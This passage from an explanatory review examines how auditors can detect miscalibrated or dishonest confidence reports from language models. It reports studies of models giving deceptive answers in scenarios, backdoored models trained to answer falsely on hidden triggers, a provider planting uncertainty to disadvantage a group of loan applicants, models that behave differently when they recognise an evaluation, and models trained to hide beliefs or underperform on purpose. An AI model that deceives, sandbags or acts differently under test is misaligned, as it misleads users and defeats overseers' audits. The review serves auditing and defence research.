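Asad and colleagues also used two sets of scenarios, DeceptionBench and MASK, without telling the models to answer falsely. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read each question, the reasoning and the answer, and flagged attempts to mislead. It flagged 47% of Qwen's answers on DeceptionBench and 27% on MASK. For Qwen and a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, average belief was 26% to 60% in flagged answers and 71% to 88% in the others.

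Some of these cases are only loosely "unprompted." In one, the user told the model to play a salesperson for counterfeit fashion and asked how it would convince customers that an item is authentic. Qwen suggested describing the item's luxury look without naming a brand, and rated its commitment at 75% and its belief at 5%. The system prompt contained no request for a falsehood, but the user had asked for help misleading people.

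Low belief was a fairly good sign of deception in these two models. The chance that belief was lower in a flagged answer than in an unflagged one was 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on the two sets, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Low commitment did worse in all four comparisons, with scores of 0.56 to 0.73. Asad and colleagues also report scores of up to 0.99, but those scores combine answers from prompts that requested falsehoods and prompts that didn't, so they partly measure how well belief distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. For a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, belief on DeceptionBench averaged 78% in the 27 flagged answers that could be compared and 76% in the unflagged ones, so low belief would not have identified the flagged answers.

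The map depends on whether the auditor collects the model's ratings of belief or of commitment. If a model states 5% belief in its false answers, the gap is only +5 points, so a map of belief would show almost no miscalibration, and a system with a confidence threshold would withhold those answers. A map of commitment could show a gap of 80 points on the same answers.

Users may respond more to commitment. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one rated higher in commitment. They did not see the ratings, so they were reacting to the wording or content. A map of belief does not measure how convincing an answer sounds, and users get no warning if the model in a product is never asked what it believes.

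### False answers behind a trigger

Belief can fail as a warning when training has tied false answers to a trigger, a detail in the input that sets off a behavior. Asad and colleagues tested published models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to analyze. The last column gives the chance that a false answer given with the trigger had a lower belief than a right answer given without it.

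| Model and trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Belief in false answers | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, name | 98% | 52% | 84% | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-27B, time | 97% | 20% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, greeting | 95% | 28% | 55% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, time | 97% | 4% | 58% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, name | 97% | 6% | 87% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, greeting | 96% | 41% | 45% | 0.85 |

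In five of the six cases, belief still helped somewhat to distinguish false answers from right ones. For Qwen2.5-72B with a name as the trigger, belief was about the same for false answers (87%) as for right ones (89%). This model was underconfident by about 8 points on messages without the trigger and overconfident by about 80 points on messages with it. An auditor who sampled only messages without the trigger would raise the model's confidence, including on the triggered answers.

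Asad and colleagues suggest that this model behaves as though it believes the answer it was trained to give, so it may not be lying. The gap harms users just as much either way, but a method that looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes may find none.

### A provider that plants uncertainty

The company that runs a model can also distort the model's stated confidence, and may want it to be too low. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract regulators, so the lender makes its model uncertain about them instead. Its rules, which look cautious, then send these applicants into long reviews that many will abandon.

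Rabanser and colleagues retrained classifiers to be less confident about a chosen group without making them less accurate. In one test, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The retraining aimed for a confidence of about 60% in this group. The group's accuracy was 93.6% before retraining and 93.7% after, so an accuracy audit would not have detected the change in confidence.

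A miscalibration map suits this case well, provided it covers the group. With confidence at 60% and accuracy at 94%, the gap is −34 points, far larger than most of the gaps in earlier sections. However, the confidence here is a classifier's output probability, and Rabanser and colleagues did not test whether a provider could do the same to a chatbot's stated confidence.

An outside auditor also needs to know that the confidence figures came from the provider's real model, which the provider may want to keep secret. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it:

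1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers.
2. The provider commits to a model, which means that it can't change the model during the audit without the auditor noticing.
3. The provider proves that this model produced the confidence for every reference case.
4. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence and reveals only whether the gap in every bin is below a public limit.

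This prevents the provider from inventing confidence figures for the audit, but the result depends on the reference cases. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the reference data, the tampering became much harder to detect. They also prove that someone can build a network whose outputs match the original's exactly outside a chosen region but differ inside it. Reference cases from outside that region would not reveal the change, however many were used.

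Sorting by confidence alone also hides part of the gap. In the loan test, the error in the targeted bin was only 11 points, probably because the bin also held other applicants for whom the model's confidence of around 60% was justified. The calibration error over the whole set rose only from 0.009 to 0.029. An auditor who suspects discrimination should run the same proof separately for each group that the provider might want to avoid.

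Failing the audit doesn't prove intent, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. The proof also takes a long time for large models. It took 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model but 333 seconds for a model that guesses ages from photographs, or nearly four days for 1,000 photographs. Large language models are far bigger than either of these models.

### Outsiders who alter inputs

People outside the company can also lower stated confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that changing a prompt without changing its meaning could cut average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers. Most of the common defenses did not help. They tested older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

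A map made from ordinary questions shows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy for those questions. An altered question with the same meaning may lie close to them in an embedding and so receive the same correction. If the alteration lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer, a system that only shows answers above a confidence threshold will withhold right answers it would normally show. If the alteration also changes the answer, the accuracy recorded for the ordinary questions no longer applies.

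### What sampled questions cannot rule out

A map describes a model's behavior on the questions someone sampled, so it isn't reliable evidence about behavior that appears only with a rare trigger or when nobody is watching.

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs, and an auditor tests 10,000 random questions. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 = 9.5%.

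She would need about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and a single triggered answer would look like any other confident mistake. She would need about two million questions to collect 20 triggered answers, which is enough for a rough estimate of the gap.

The trigger wouldn't show up in the averages either. A gap of 80 points on one input in 100,000 changes the overall gap by less than a thousandth of a point. But a person who knows the trigger can use it whenever they like, so how rarely it appears in ordinary questions is a poor guide to the damage it could do.

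Dishonest reports are even harder to sample when a model behaves differently under test. If it reports its confidence honestly whenever a question looks like part of an evaluation, and all the auditor's questions look that way, she will never see a dishonest report, however many questions she asks. Shi and colleagues cite research in which leading models changed their behavior when they recognized an evaluation. That research did not measure stated confidence, but it makes it unsafe to assume that models report confidence the same way in evaluations and in ordinary use.

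Here, the test questions differ from users' questions in the one respect that matters, and the auditor doesn't know what it is. This problem is separate from the mathematical limits on certifying individual answers, which apply even when both sets of questions come from the same source.

### Asking again in a fresh conversation

One check is to show the answer to the same model in a new conversation, without the instructions that produced it. When Asad and colleagues did this with answers from the scenarios that had not requested falsehoods, Qwen3-32B and GLM gave the flagged answers an average belief of 16% to 56% and the unflagged ones 77% to 81%. When the original prompt had requested a falsehood, belief usually rose without that instruction, but on DeceptionBench and MASK it was still at most 27%.

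Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less confident in an answer that appears to come from someone else, so a drop in confidence in the new conversation isn't by itself evidence of deception. The auditor needs to compare suspect answers with ordinary ones that she has rechecked in the same way.

The method works when the distortion comes from the first conversation. If the trigger is in the question itself, it will still be there in the new conversation. A model with a lasting reason to defend its answers could inflate its rating in both conversations. Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate these ratings.

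### Comparing reports with and without a stake

The auditor can also ask the same questions when the model has something to gain and when it doesn't, as Arghal and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues list such comparisons among the main ways to detect strategic deception. If a model's overconfidence is only habitual, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy should be about the same in both conditions, so a difference suggests that the incentive matters.

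Accuracy fell inside the game, so she needs a third condition, with a prompt of the same length and format that describes a game with no payoff for being used. This would help separate the effect of the stake from the effect of a long, distracting prompt. She should also compare confidence and accuracy separately, because the model can inflate its stated confidence but not its accuracy.

This test can detect only a response to the stakes the auditor thinks of. If training has taught a model to sound confident because people prefer confident answers, it will do so in both conditions, and the test will find no difference between them. The map will still show the overconfidence, but the test won't reveal its cause.

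### Signals from inside the model

Researchers have tried to detect lies from a model's internal activations or token probabilities, which may be harder for the model to control than its words. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two were probes on the activations. A third asked the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looked for unusual probabilities in its replies. The fourth was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the tested model's written reasoning and its answer.

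They first tested models prompted to lie, and then 13 models trained to hide something. One kind had learned to assume the user was female and to deny doing so when asked. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50. The prompted results are for the models from which the researchers built the 13.

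| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe from earlier work | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activation probe on the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies. That score is partly an artifact, because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Lies would be harder to detect in a model whose written reasoning left that belief out.

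Even at 0.82, a flag from the detector would be weak evidence that a particular answer is a lie. Suppose that one answer in 100 is a lie, and the detector catches 82% of lies and clears 82% of honest answers. Only about one flag in 23 would be correct. The detector could still help an auditor choose which answers to examine.

Testing these detectors is difficult because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained for such tests, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so researchers can build reliable tests only from lies that are detectable in some setting. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support high-confidence claims about what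 a model believes. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, though someone trying to conceal a model's beliefs might.

All four detectors did better on prompted lies with more capable models, across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. Whether the same holds for trained lies is unknown.

### Test questions that nobody can recognize

Keeping the test questions secret prevents a provider from tuning its model to them and the model from learning them in training. But the model can still recognize a question as a test by its style, because a four-option exam question looks different from a pharmacist's hurried message.

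The auditor can avoid this by marking real questions that she picks at random after the model has answered them, so that nothing in a question can show whether she will mark it. Asking for confidence can also give the test away if the system normally shows answers without a confidence figure and she asks for one only on the questions she will mark. To prevent this, the system would have to ask for confidence on every question, or on a random share much larger than the sample she marks.

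A random sample of real use covers ordinary behavior when nobody seems to be watching, including any inflated confidence that the product's own incentives cause. A sample of 10,000 questions still has only a 9.5% chance of including the rare trigger. But in a service that answers a million questions a day, the trigger would appear about ten times a day, and some of the people affected might complain. Complaints about confident mistakes are too biased a sample for measuring a gap, but they can help the auditor find what the mistaken answers have in common. She can then write as many questions containing the trigger as she needs and measure the gap there as she would in any other region.
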